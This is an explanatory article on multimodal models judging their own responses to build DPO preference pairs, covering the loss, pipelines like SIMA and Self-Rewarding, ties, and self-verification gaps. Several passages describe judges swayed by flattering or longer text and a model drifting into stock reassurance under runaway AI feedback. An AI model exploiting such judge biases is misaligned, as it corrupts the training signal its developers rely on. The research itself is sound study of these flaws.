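# Using a multimodal model to judge its own responses for preference training, and the biases this introduces

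## Preference pairs and a model that labels its own

Preference training is the stage after a language model's initial training in which developers shape how it answers. Self-judged preference training differs from other forms in that the model is improved using its own labels. It writes two or more answers to a prompt and judges which is better. Training then makes the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. Researchers developed the method on text-only models, and in 2024 several groups applied it to multimodal models, which take images, video or audio as well as text.

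### The pair and its labeller

A preference pair is a prompt with two responses, one labeled chosen and the other rejected. For a model that takes images, the prompt includes the image. *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement* (2024), a study in which an image model ranks its own answers, stores each training example as an image, a question, a positive response and a negative response. The labels record only which response is preferred, so both may be wrong or both fine. Wang, Ramnath and colleagues note in their survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) that pairs became the standard format partly because people find it easier to compare two answers than to grade one.

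At first, people labelled the preference pairs. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes a procedure in which a model writes two answers to each prompt and human labellers pick the one they prefer. Developers often use these choices to train a reward model, a separate network that reads a prompt and a response and outputs a number. The reward model can then rank any amount of new text.

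The other option is to ask a general-purpose language model. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) did this at Anthropic with text-only models in *Constitutional AI*. They showed a "feedback model" a conversation, a written principle, such as a request to pick the less harmful reply, and two replies labelled A and B. They then recorded the probability the model gave each letter. This produced 182,831 harmlessness comparisons, which they used alongside 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness. The feedback model was usually a separate pretrained model, so it was not judging its own responses. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) came closer to self-judging. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, it found that AI labels improved a model even when the labeller was no larger than the model being trained.

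Multimodal projects have used both people and models to label preference data. *Aligning Large Vision-Language Models by Deep Reinforcement Learning and Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists one project in which people corrected individual segments of responses, and others in which a second model such as Qwen2 ranked or filtered them. The choice affects the kind of error in the data. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the rule of thumb that human labels are noisy but have little bias, while AI labels have little noise but a lot of bias. Noise partly averages out over many thousands of pairs, but bias does not, because it skews every pair in the same direction.

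### What training does with a pair

Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method of Rafailov and colleagues, trains the model on the pairs directly, with no reward model in between. For one pair, with the image written into the formula, the loss that training tries to reduce is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x, I)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x, I)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x, I)}\right)$$

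and the full loss is the average over all pairs. The symbols mean the following:

- $x$ is the question and $I$ the image; $y_w$ is the chosen ("winning") response and $y_l$ the rejected ("losing") one.
- $\pi_\theta(y \mid x, I)$ is the probability that the model in training writes response $y$ to that question and image. $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that usually dates from just before this training.
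- $\beta$ is a positive number that sets how strongly training holds the model to the reference.
- $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Logarithms are natural.

The formula comes from treating $\beta \log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ as a reward for a response. The full reward has another term, which *PEA-DPO* (2026) writes, for the multimodal case, as a function of only the prompt and the image. Both responses in a pair share a prompt and an image, so that term cancels when we subtract one reward from the other. The logistic function converts the difference in rewards into a probability that a labeller prefers $y_w$. The loss is large when that probability is low.

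Suppose a model is shown a photograph of three mugs on a table and asked how many there are. It gives probability 0.02 to "There are three mugs on the table", 0.04 to "There are four mugs on the table", and 0.94 to all other responses combined. We set $\beta$ to 0.1, as in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Yuan, Pang and colleagues, 2024). Before training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1 and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$.

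Now let "three" be the chosen response. In a toy model with one adjustable score per answer, each training step raises the score of "three", lowers the score of "four" by the same amount and leaves the other scores alone. After enough steps the two probabilities have swapped, to 0.04 for "three" and 0.02 for "four". The logarithms of the two ratios are now 0.693 and −0.693, a difference of 1.386. Multiplying by $\beta$ gives 0.139, and the loss has dropped to 0.626.

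| State of the model | P("three") | P("four") | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.693 |
| After training with "three" as the chosen response | 0.040 | 0.020 | 0.626 |
| After the same amount of training with the labels swapped | 0.010 | 0.078 | 0.626 |
| Another possible outcome with "three" as the chosen response | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.626 |

Swapping the labels exchanges the two terms inside the loss. At the start of training, this reverses the gradient without changing its size, so the model moves towards "four" as readily as it moved towards "three", and its loss falls by the same amount. A falling loss therefore shows that the model is fitting its labels, not that the labels are right.

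DPO also scales each push by how far the model's current probabilities, measured against the reference, contradict the label. Suppose the model has reached the second row of the table and is then trained on the same pair with the wrong label. The scaling factor is 0.535, compared with 0.465 for the correct label, so the wrong label gets a larger push. The standard loss also does not account for how sure the labeller was, so it treats a near tie the same as a clear win. Bai and colleagues, who trained a separate preference model on their AI labels, found that keeping the graded probabilities for A and B worked much better than using all-or-nothing labels.

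In the last row of the table, both probabilities have fallen, "four" by more than "three", but the loss is the same 0.626 because the formula uses only the gap between the two ratios. In real models, the two responses share most of their words and all of the model's weights, and Lambert reports that both probabilities commonly fall. The lost probability goes to unlabelled text outside the pair. DPO therefore makes chosen answers more likely relative to rejected ones, but not necessarily more likely overall.

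### Letting each round write the next round's data

A fixed set of pairs starts to go out of date as soon as training changes the model, so iterative DPO generates new pairs in every round. Xu, Lee and colleagues (2023) introduced this method for text-only models in *Some things are more CRINGE than others*. They trained a model on human-labelled pairs, used it to generate four responses to each of a new set of prompts, scored the responses with a separate reward model, and kept the best and worst as a new pair. Then they trained again on both the old and new pairs. On AlpacaFarm, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of an older OpenAI model, the second round raised the win rate of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model from 50.2% to 53.6%.

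Later work usually starts each round from the previous round's model, which gives a series $M_1, M_2, M_3$ in which each model produces the data for the next. The model doesn't have to judge itself in this scheme. *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization* (2024) builds the same kind of series with labels that come from checking whether the final answer is correct. In the iterative setup that *AIPO* (2024) describes, the reference model is also updated each round, which matters more when the model judges itself than when the labels come from such a check. The loss then ties the model to its own latest version and has no term that measures how far the series has moved from its starting point.

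### The model as its own judge

A self-judge replaces the labeller in this loop, so the model in training evaluates the responses it has just written. Yuan and colleagues popularized the idea with Llama 2 70B, a text-only model that scored its own answers over successive rounds of DPO.

The most obvious attraction of having a model label its own preference pairs is cost. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* put an AI label at $0.06 and a human one at $0.67 in 2023. Lambert's figures for 2026 are under $0.01 for an AI label and $1 or more, sometimes above $10, for a human one. But any AI labeler offers this kind of saving. A developer who can get a stronger outside model to label a pair for under a cent saves little by using the weaker model in training instead. The saving matters more when no stronger model exists, or when the developer may not train on the stronger model's outputs.

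Another advantage is that the pairs reflect the model's current mistakes. If the model has stopped miscounting mugs and started inventing spoons, the new pairs will include invented spoons. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. According to Lambert, the work on Tülu 3, an open text model from late 2024, indicated that some of the responses should come from the model in training. Two later open models, Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, were trained on pairs in which every chosen response came from a large Qwen model and every rejected one from a very small Qwen model, on the theory that the gap in quality matters more than who wrote the text. Two samples from one model tend to have a small gap, and *AIPO* reports that their similarity makes them hard to rank even for a separate reward model. An outside judge could also label the model's own responses just as well, so this advantage isn't a reason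 for the model to judge itself either.

The argument specific to self-judging is that the judge changes with the model, so it can improve during training, though it can also get worse. A reward model learns from the responses of an early version of the model, so as training continues it must score text that is less and less like its training data. Wang and colleagues call this staleness. Yuan and colleagues argued that a frozen reward model also limits progress because it cannot improve along with the model. They hoped that better answering and better judging would reinforce each other, but expected the effect to level off eventually.

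A model may have the same weaknesses when it judges responses as when it writes them. If it tends to see four mugs in the photograph, it will tend to write "four", and may well mark "four" as correct when it judges the response. Training then does what the swapped row of the table describes. Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* that the less a reward depends on anything independent of the model, the more exposed it is to correlated errors. Bai and colleagues (2022) saw a mild case of runaway AI feedback. Models that they trained against it for too long began to add stock reassurance to most replies to hostile prompts, telling users that they were "valid, valued, and cared for".

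A model may still be able to judge its own responses usefully, because judging is sometimes easier than writing. Someone who miscounts at first glance may catch the error on seeing "three" and "four" side by side. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He, Zuo et al., 2026) provides early evidence for this in text-only reasoning, where having the model verify its own answers gave steady improvement on tasks whose answers are easier to check than to produce. The usefulness of self-judging depends on how often the model's errors as a judge coincide with its errors as a writer.

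### Three signals that share a name

Researchers use "self-rewarding" and similar terms for several signals that work quite differently. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) lists a model's judgments of its own responses, majority vote, and confidence as separate signals.

To give a verdict in words, the model receives a new prompt containing the question, one or more responses, and an instruction to evaluate them, then writes out a preference or a score. Yuan and colleagues used this signal, and it is the main subject here. The letter probabilities that Bai and colleagues used also count as verdicts, since they measure how likely the model is to give a particular verdict rather than how likely it is to produce the response.

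The probability that the model assigns to its own text can serve as a reward without an evaluation prompt. One version in He and colleagues' catalogue uses the average log-probability of the tokens in a response, $\frac{1}{|y|}\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$, where $|y|$ is the number of tokens. This method assumes that the model is more confident in correct responses. In the mug example, it would pick "four".

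Agreement among samples rewards the final answer that the model gives most often when asked the same question many times. If the model answers "four" twice as often as "three", counting every phrasing of each, "four" also wins this vote. Yang and colleagues cite a multimodal version, MM-UPT. Voting requires answers that a program can match against one another, and a free-form description of a photograph has no final answer to count.

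Unlike the other two signals, a verdict in words can depart from the probabilities the model assigns to its own responses, because the judge sees a new input, often with both candidates in view. This is its main advantage, but it also allows new errors, since the order, length and style of the candidates can now sway the result. Findings about one signal do not automatically apply to another. He and colleagues show that confidence and agreement rewards all strengthen whatever the model already favoured, but they explicitly exclude methods like that of Yuan and colleagues from the analysis. Nor can readers tell from the training format which signal a paper used. *SUDER* (2025), a multimodal method with "self-rewards" in its title, trains on best and worst samples much as a self-judging method would, but its reward is a computed score, not a verdict in words.

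### What the image adds

When a multimodal model judges responses, its verdict should depend on the image. "There are three mugs on the table" and "There are four mugs on the table" are equally fluent and almost equally long, so the judge needs the photograph to tell which is better. Visual grounding is the degree to which a response or a verdict depends on what the image or video shows. If a judge would return the same verdict with a different photograph, its label carries no information about the actual one.

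The DPO loss does not prevent training on labels that were chosen without looking at the image. The symbol $I$ in the formula means only that the model receives the image when training computes its probabilities. The model can reduce its loss by making "three" more likely for every photograph of a table.

One early response was to give the judge more information. In *ISR-DPO* (2024), a video model judges two of its own answers using both the video and its own detailed description of the video, which it refines each round. The description puts the visual evidence into words, which are easier to compare with an answer. But because the same model writes the description, an object it overlooks in the video can be missing from the description too.

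## How a model produces and labels a pair of responses

In each round of self-judged training, developers choose prompts, sample responses from the current model, prompt that model to judge them, read its verdicts, form pairs, and then train on those pairs. Two systems from 2024 illustrate most of the options for these steps. In the text-only system of Yuan and colleagues, the model scores one response at a time. In SIMA, the method from *Enhancing Visual-Language Modality Alignment in Large Vision Language Models via Self-Improvement*, a vision-language model sees two of its own responses together and picks the better one.

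### Choosing prompts and sampling responses

Self-judging removes the need for human labels on new responses, but it still needs prompts. Yuan and colleagues had a fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, write new prompts from eight examples, and filtered out those that closely resembled existing ones. SIMA instead reuses 17,000 questions about images from the instruction data of LLaVA-1.5, the open model it trains. These questions come with reference answers, which SIMA needs later. But LLaVA-1.5 has already trained on those answers, so its mistakes on these images may differ from its mistakes on new ones.

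A prompt is useful only if the responses to it differ in quality. To build *Multimodal RewardBench*, a test set for multimodal judges, Yasunaga, Zettlemoyer and Ghazvininejad (2025) sampled ten responses from a single model to each knowledge and mathematics question. They discarded 20% of the questions because the ten responses were all right or all wrong. *Visual Preference Optimization with Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) tries to avoid such questions by keeping only image questions on which four different models disagree.

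The next choice is how many responses to sample and at what temperature, a setting that controls how random they are. Yuan and colleagues sampled four responses per prompt at a temperature of 0.7. SIMA produces two, one by greedy decoding, which always takes the most probable next token, and one by sampling at a temperature of 0.8. Average benchmark results improved as SIMA's developers raised that temperature from 0.2 to 0.8. They think this is because responses sampled at a higher temperature contain more invented details, which widens the gap between the two responses.

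Yu and colleagues sample 32 responses per prompt. A larger set is more likely to contain one clearly good and one clearly bad response, but judging it takes more compute. The judge is also more likely to badly overrate at least one response in a larger set, and that response will often get the top score.

### Writing the judge prompt

Yuan and colleagues ask the judge to score each response out of 5, adding one point at a time. A response earns a point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering its basic elements usefully. The fourth is for a clear, well-organised answer written from an AI assistant's perspective, and the fifth is for expert, engaging and well-tailored content. The judge writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the score. None of the five points depends directly on whether the response is true. If developers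 used this rubric for images, a fluent description that didn't match the image could score well.

SIMA's prompt focuses on visual accuracy. Its three criteria are whether a response describes the right objects, the right relationships between them, and the right attributes, such as colour. The prompt then gives two demonstrations, each with a question, a reference answer, two responses and a verdict for the judge to imitate. The new question, its reference answer and the two responses follow. The judge must compare each response with the reference and put the number of the better one in double brackets.

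The reference makes this task easier than unaided self-judgment. Without it, the judge must count the mugs in the photograph and may repeat its own miscount, but if the reference mentions three mugs, the judge can reject "four" by comparing two pieces of text, without using the photograph. SIMA's criteria are worded as comparisons with the reference. The reference also brings in outside information, because LLaVA's developers used GPT-4 to create their instruction data. But it can mislead the judge, which is prompted to penalise objects that the reference does not mention, so a response that correctly mentions a spoon in the background may lose to one that omits it.

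*References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Shi, Liu et al., 2026) measured the effect of references on text-only judges. With the paper's own prompt and no reference, eleven open models agreed with human choices 73.7% of the time on average. Agreement rose to 79.1% when the prompt included an answer from GPT-4o and instructions for using it. References helped much less with older prompts. Agreement was 72.3% with a plain prompt, 73.3% when judges first wrote their own reference, and 74.0% when that same prompt used GPT-4o's answer instead. The instructions for using a reference therefore seem to matter as much as having one.

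References also helped in training, though self-judging improved the model on text even without them. Shi and colleagues first fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on answers from DeepSeek-V3, a much stronger model, and then had it judge its own responses for DPO. Its score on AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers, rose from 53.9 to 67.5 without references and to 73.1 with them.

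Another option is to have frontier models write a separate checklist for each image question, with a weight and a reference fact for each item, as Yu and colleagues do. These checklists raised the average accuracy of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL model on five tests of multimodal judging from 71.7% to 74.8%. Asking the model to reason step by step instead lowered its accuracy to 69.2%. Shi and colleagues also found slightly lower accuracy when judges wrote an explanation before choosing.

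The SIMA paper includes a comparison of two descriptions of a market that shows a judge's justification can be only loosely related to its verdict. Without the three criteria, the judge calls the second description more accurate but picks the first. With the criteria, it correctly picks the second, but it still faults the first for mentioning a backpack, wrongly claiming that the reference doesn't mention one.

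### Reading the verdict

A program then extracts the verdict from the judge's text, usually by searching for a pattern such as a number after "Score:". *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a text-only successor to the work of Yuan and colleagues, discards any judgment without a valid score. In *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) instead read the judge's probabilities for the answer letters, as Bai and colleagues do, and use C for a tie. Developers who train their own model can always do this because they have access to its probabilities.

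The judge has to follow the scoring format. Yuan and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on 1,630 examples of judging, selected because their scores agreed with human rankings. When they left these examples out, the model did not always follow the format, and its scores tended to converge on 4. They could then form only 541 pairs for the first round of DPO and 429 for the second, compared with 3,964 and 6,942 in the main experiment. Much of the self-judge's usefulness therefore came from human preference data.

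A judge that samples its text can also give the same response different scores on different attempts. Yuan and colleagues average three scores per response, *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* averages eleven, and Yu and colleagues take the median of three for each item on the checklist. Repeated scoring reduces this random variation but not the judge's bias. Averaging also makes exact ties rarer because averages can be fractions. For example, scores of 4, 4 and 5 give 4.33.

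### Ties and the choice of pair

Yuan and colleagues pair the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one, and drop the prompt if the two scores are equal. This rule does not specify which response to use when several share the top score. *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* (2026) describes picking one of them at random, in a text-only pipeline with an outside judge.

A judge's measured accuracy also depends on how ties are counted. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score text responses from 0 to 100, and the two scores were identical in 59.8% of 7,000 pairs. GPT-5 agreed with the reference labels on 75.2% of the pairs in which neither its scores nor the reference labels were tied. Its accuracy was 60.5% with each tie counted as half right, and would be about 30% if ties counted as errors.

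Yuan and colleagues tried two judge prompts on the same fine-tuned Llama 2 70B. The model ordered 26.6% of pairs the same way as human raters when the prompt described the five scores as multiple-choice categories, and 65.1% when it used the additive rubric. The researchers suggest that the additive rubric lets the model break the task into smaller checks.

Ties may partly explain why the accuracy was only 26.6%. A judge that guesses and always picks an order is right half the time, but one that tied on half the pairs and guessed on the rest would score 25% if ties counted as errors. Yuan and colleagues do not say how they counted ties. Ties are probably not the whole explanation, because the scores from the multiple-choice prompt also had a negative rank correlation with the human order (−0.18, compared with 0.25 for the additive prompt). The wording of the prompt clearly made a large difference,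 but the gap of 38.5 points may reflect both better judgment and fewer ties.

Pairing the highest-scoring response with the lowest-scoring one gives the widest gap, but researchers disagree about whether that is best. *Differential Information Distribution* (2025) notes that some methods maximise the gap while others use responses that differ only slightly. *Finding the Sweet Spot* (2025) tests the choice by training 21 models on pairs from different parts of the score range.

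Yu and colleagues tested the effect of gap size on image tasks. Among pairs that passed a minimum gap, choosing the widest gave an average benchmark score of 61.0, choosing at random gave 60.8, and choosing the narrowest gave 60.0. Their rule that the chosen response must satisfy nearly all the essential checklist items, and the rejected one must have a definite flaw, mattered more. Without it, the score fell to 58.4. This fits the theoretical argument in *What Matters in Data for DPO?* (2025) that the data must include responses that are good in absolute terms, not just clearly preferred to the alternative.

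Recent pipelines often combine several such rules. For helpfulness data, *LLM-jp-4 Technical Report* requires a top score above 6 and a gap of at least 2 points, and excludes pairs where one response is more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

### One photograph from prompt to pair

Suppose the photograph of three mugs shows one blue mug and two white ones, with a folded newspaper beside them. The prompt is "What is on the table?" The model samples four responses and scores each one three times on a five-point scale that covers accuracy and helpfulness. The scores here are invented.

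| Response | Scores | Average |
|---|---|---|
| A: "Three mugs and a folded newspaper." | 4, 4, 3 | 3.67 |
| B: "Three mugs, one blue and two white, beside a folded newspaper." | 4, 5, 4 | 4.33 |
| C: "Four mugs and a folded newspaper." | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 |
| D: "Three mugs, a folded newspaper and a silver spoon." | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 |

C has the lowest average and becomes the rejected response. B and D tie for the highest, although D mentions a spoon that is not there. If the program breaks the tie at random, D has an even chance of becoming the chosen response. Training would then make D's invented spoon more likely relative to C's wrong count.

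The developer could ask the model to compare B and D directly, once in each order. If the model picks whichever response comes first, the two verdicts contradict each other and the result is another tie. If the developer also provides a reference answer that lists three mugs and a newspaper, the model only has to check that the spoon is not on the list, and it picks B in both orders.

The finished training pair contains the photograph, the question, B as the chosen response and C as the rejected one, but not the scores or justifications. DPO then makes B more likely relative to C. B has the right count, but it is also longer and mentions colours. The pair does not record which of these differences led to the label, so training can reinforce all of them.

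### What training on these pairs achieved

Training on the pairs can take little compute. SIMA trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 for three passes through the data in 15 hours on a single A100 GPU. It used LoRA, which trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. To decide when to stop training, Yuan and colleagues had an outside model, Claude 2, compare the latest responses with earlier ones every 200 steps.

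GPT-4 then compared the resulting models on 256 test prompts. It saw each pair of answers in both orders, and contradictory verdicts counted as ties. The baseline is Llama 2 70B fine-tuned on human-written answers. $M_1$ was also fine-tuned on the judging examples, and $M_2$ and $M_3$ come from $M_1$ after one and two rounds of DPO on answers the model judged itself.

| Comparison | First model wins | Second model wins | Ties |
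|---|---|---|---|
| $M_1$ against baseline | 30.5% | 30.9% | 38.6% |
| $M_2$ against $M_1$ | 55.5% | 11.7% | 32.8% |
| $M_2$ against baseline | 49.2% | 14.5% | 36.3% |
| $M_3$ against $M_2$ | 47.7% | 12.5% | 39.8% |
| $M_3$ against baseline | 62.5% | 9.8% | 27.7% |

The judging examples alone made no difference to the answers, so the improvement came from the DPO rounds. The researchers' own blind comparisons on 50 prompts gave similar results. The rejected responses seem to have been essential. When Yuan and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model on 11,254 of its own responses that had scored a perfect 5, it won 29% of comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%. The model's win rate did not improve in mathematics and logical reasoning. Its responses also grew longer each round, which may partly explain GPT-4's preference. The model became slightly more accurate as a judge between rounds.

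SIMA improved the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on all 14 benchmarks tested, by an average of 7.5% relative to the original scores. The paper also repeats the procedure without the three visual criteria in the judge prompt. The table shows a selection of the results.

| Benchmark | Original model | SIMA without criteria | Full SIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object (lower is better) | 50.8% | 41.5% | 40.9% |
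| MM-Hal, a graded test of hallucination | 2.04 | 2.12 | 2.30 |
| Mementos, objects in image sequences | 39.3% | 41.6% | 46.1% |
| Mementos, behaviour in image sequences | 23.0% | 23.9% | 26.0% |
| LLaVA in the Wild, open-ended questions | 63.4 | 63.3 | 66.1 |
| ScienceQA, illustrated science questions | 66.8 | 68.9 | 69.1 |
| TextVQA, reading text in images | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.5 |
| MMBench, general image understanding | 64.3 | 64.0 | 64.9 |

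The criteria changed the verdict on about a fifth of the pairs and brought the judge closer to human choices. They account for most of the trained model's improvement on MM-Hal and Mementos, but training without them also led to far fewer invented objects in captions. The judge saw the reference answer in every SIMA experiment, so the results do not show how well LLaVA could have judged without it.

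Self-judging with the reference worked better than using the reference alone. When the developers skipped the judging and used the reference as the chosen response and the model's own answer as the rejected one, 47.3% of captions still contained an invented object.

A model's own responses can also be useful for training when the model doesn't judge them itself. In *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026), automatic checks that take little compute help to label a vision model's responses, and one round of DPO on the resulting pairs reduces hallucination by 3 to 6 points on CHAIR, the measure used in the first row of the table. But the quality of the labels is critical. Yu and colleagues labelled responses that Qwen3-VL had written to questions about diagrams, charts and science. The model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 81.1 to 75.8 with labels based only on the outcome,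 but rose from 81.1 to 82.7 with labels based on the checklists.

### Pairwise judging compared with scoring

Scoring $n$ responses takes $n$ judgments, while comparing every pair takes $n(n-1)/2$. Shi and colleagues compared all pairs among five responses to each of 60,000 prompts, which took 600,000 judgments. Scoring each response once would have taken 300,000. Sorting the responses would take fewer comparisons than judging every pair, but it is unreliable because a judge may prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. Tripathi and colleagues observed such inconsistencies in 10.8% of samples with the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 and in 7.6% with the 70-billion-parameter version.

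In practice the difference can disappear, because developers repeat scores to reduce noise. Yuan and colleagues score each of four responses three times, which takes 12 judgments per prompt, the same as comparing the responses pairwise in both orders. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* scores each of seven responses eleven times, which takes 77 judgments, while comparing them pairwise in both orders would take 42.

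The bigger difference between scoring responses and comparing them directly is how often they produce ties. When Landesberg had GPT-5 compare the same 7,000 pairs directly, ties fell from 59.8% to 3.9%, and accuracy with ties counted as half right rose from 60.5% to 80.6%. Where the scores had tied but the reference labels favored one response, GPT-5 nearly always picked a side and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could detect differences that the scores had hidden.

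Tripathi and colleagues gave text-only judges pairs of responses of equal quality, which should be judged ties. Four open Llama and Qwen models judged 85% to 93% of the pairs to be ties when scoring the responses, but only 2% to 7% when comparing them. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) reports a similar result for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini. Their average scores for two sets of responses did not differ significantly, yet in direct comparisons both models kept picking winners, and often picked a different one when asked again.

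Pairwise judging thus detects real differences that scoring misses, but it also produces preferences where no real difference exists. Which effect dominates depends on the quality gap between the responses. In Landesberg's tests, accuracy on the pairs that scoring had tied ranged from 94.1% when the gap was large to 66.3% when it was small. Two samples from one model are often close in quality, so self-judged training tends to rely on the less accurate judgments. When a scoring judge gives a tie, the developer loses a training pair. A forced choice keeps the pair, but DPO trains on it as a full preference even if the choice was arbitrary.

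The two formats are also open to different biases. Tripathi and colleagues rewrote the responses a judge had rejected, making them sound more assertive, elaborate or flattering without changing their content. This reversed about 35% of pairwise verdicts but only 9% of those based on scores. Part of that gap may arise because scores often tie, leaving fewer preferences to reverse. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (2025) cites other work in which direct comparison made both human and model judges more sensitive to length and tone. However, text written specifically to fool a judge deceives a scoring judge more easily. But a scoring judge sees only one response at a time, so it cannot favour a response for coming first or second.

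## How much a self-assigned label says about quality

A self-assigned label is worth training on only if the response it favours is usually the better one. This is more likely when the model judges better than it writes. Judging may be easier because the model only has to choose between two finished responses or answer "yes" or "no", whereas in writing it commits to one word after another and an early mistake affects everything that follows. But judging a response about an image often takes the same ability that failed when the model wrote it.

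### The gap between generating and verifying

Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, defined the generation-verification gap as the improvement in a model's responses after a judge has filtered or reweighted them:

$$\text{gap}(f,g) = J\big(f[w(\hat{u}_g)]\big) - J(f)$$

Here $f$ is the model that writes the responses, $g$ is the model that judges them, and $J$ is their average quality. The judge gives each response a score $\hat{u}_g$, and $w$ turns the score into a weight, for example 1 above some threshold and 0 below it. In self-judging, $f$ and $g$ are the same model.

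Take the photograph of three mugs again, and suppose the model writes "three" a third of the time and "four" otherwise. As a judge, it accepts 80% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. Half of the accepted answers are then correct, so the gap is 50% minus 33%, or 17 percentage points. In general, if a share $a$ of the answers is correct and the judge accepts correct answers at rate $r$ and wrong ones at rate $e$,

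$$\text{gap} = \frac{a(1-a)(r-e)}{ar+(1-a)e}$$

The sign of the gap depends only on $r-e$. A judge that accepts "four" as often as "three" has a gap of zero, however good its explanations sound. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) uses a simpler test, in which the gap is positive if picking one of several responses gives the correct answer more often than writing a single response.

Song and colleagues sampled 128 responses per question from text-only base models in the Qwen, Llama and Yi families. Their main result is that when the judge reasoned before scoring, the relative gap (the improvement divided by the room left for improvement) on mathematics grew steadily with pretraining compute. With nearly every judging method, small models such as Llama 2 7B had no positive gap, even though they solved some of the problems. LLaVA-1.5-7B, the model that SIMA trains, is built on a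 descendant of Llama 2 7B, which makes SIMA's decision to show its judge a reference answer easier to understand.

The gap also depends on the task. Qwen2 72B solved 8.8% of small Sudoku puzzles, and filtering its answers by its own verdicts added 17 points, while the smaller Qwen2 models gained almost nothing. On trivia questions, the gap stayed below one point at every model size. The researchers argue that checking a trivia answer requires the same fact as giving it, and a model either learned that fact or did not.

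Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) reached a more hopeful conclusion about facts in *The Future of Facts*. They taught invented facts to eight open models, again using only text, and every model learned to recognise a correct statement before it could produce one. The gap between the two abilities narrowed as both improved. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the wrong answers came from different sources. Davidson and colleagues supplied theirs from outside the model, and they note that "Banana" is easier to reject as the capital of France than "London". Song's models, like any model that judges its own responses, had the harder task of rejecting wrong answers they had written themselves and so, by construction, found plausible.

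### When the judge misreads the image too

Checking a count of mugs in a photograph is not much easier than producing it, because the judge has to count the mugs in the same photograph. Asking about one specific object can still help. In *Online Self-Calibration Against Hallucination in Vision-Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) had LLaVA-1.5-7B describe 500 photographs and then asked it about each object it had invented, for example "Is there a clock in the image?" When the model answered no, they deleted the object from the caption. The share of captions with an invented object fell from 49.0% to 36.0%, and the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 14.3% to 9.3%.

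These figures imply that the model rejected only about 39% of the objects it had invented and confirmed the rest. The test included only invented objects, so a judge that answered "no" to everything would have scored perfectly. The test shows that the model can retract some errors, but it doesn't measure how many real objects the model would also delete.

In *Verification Mirage*, Jin, Zhao and colleagues (2026) measured how often six open vision-language models wrongly accepted or rejected their own answers about medical images. Each model answered a question and then, in a fresh context without a reference answer, judged whether its answer was correct. The models accepted 71.0% of wrong answers on average, and 48.5% of all their verdicts were wrong. Medical images are a hard case, since false acceptance in a smaller comparison was 22 to 34 percentage points higher on medical benchmarks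 than on general ones.

The researchers then had each model judge wrong answers from all six, without telling it which model wrote them. After they adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how persuasive each writer's errors were, all six models were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, with odds ratios from 2.32 to 8.53. A judge that accepts half of another model's comparable errors would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

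Even when a model answered the question again without seeing its first attempt, it gave the same or a compatible wrong answer 79.0% of the time. Much of the failure therefore seems to come from reading the image the same way twice, rather than from deferring to an answer the model can see. *When to Rethink* (2026) found that the success of self-verification in vision-language models also depends on the model's ability and the wording of the prompt, and that no single prompt was best across tasks.

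Pairwise judging is easier because the judge only has to prefer the correct response, not reject the wrong one outright. But a shared misreading affects pairs as well. If an image shows three mugs and the model usually counts four, both samples will often give four, and the label will depend on something other than the count. If one sample gives three, the judge may count four and reject the correct answer. On pairs like that, the label can be wrong more than half the time, even when the judge's average accuracy looks respectable.

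### What wrong labels cost

Suppose first that the judge's errors are random. At the start of training, the model equals its reference, and a correctly labelled pair produces an update proportional to

$$d = \frac{\beta}{2}\left(\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{better}} \mid x, I) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{\text{worse}} \mid x, I)\right)$$

A wrong label exchanges the two responses and produces $-d$. If the label is correct with probability $p$, the expected update is

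$$p\,d + (1-p)(-d) = (2p-1)\,d$$

Random errors therefore shrink the expected first step without changing its direction, as long as $p$ is above one half. Where variation between pairs dominates, the useful part of the total grows in proportion to the number of pairs, and the random part grows with the square root of that number. Keeping the same ratio between them despite the errors therefore takes about $1/(2p-1)^2$ times as many pairs.

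| Label accuracy | Expected first step, relative to perfect labels | Pairs needed for the same signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |
| 59% | 0.18 | About 31 times as many |
| 75% | 0.50 | 4 times as many |
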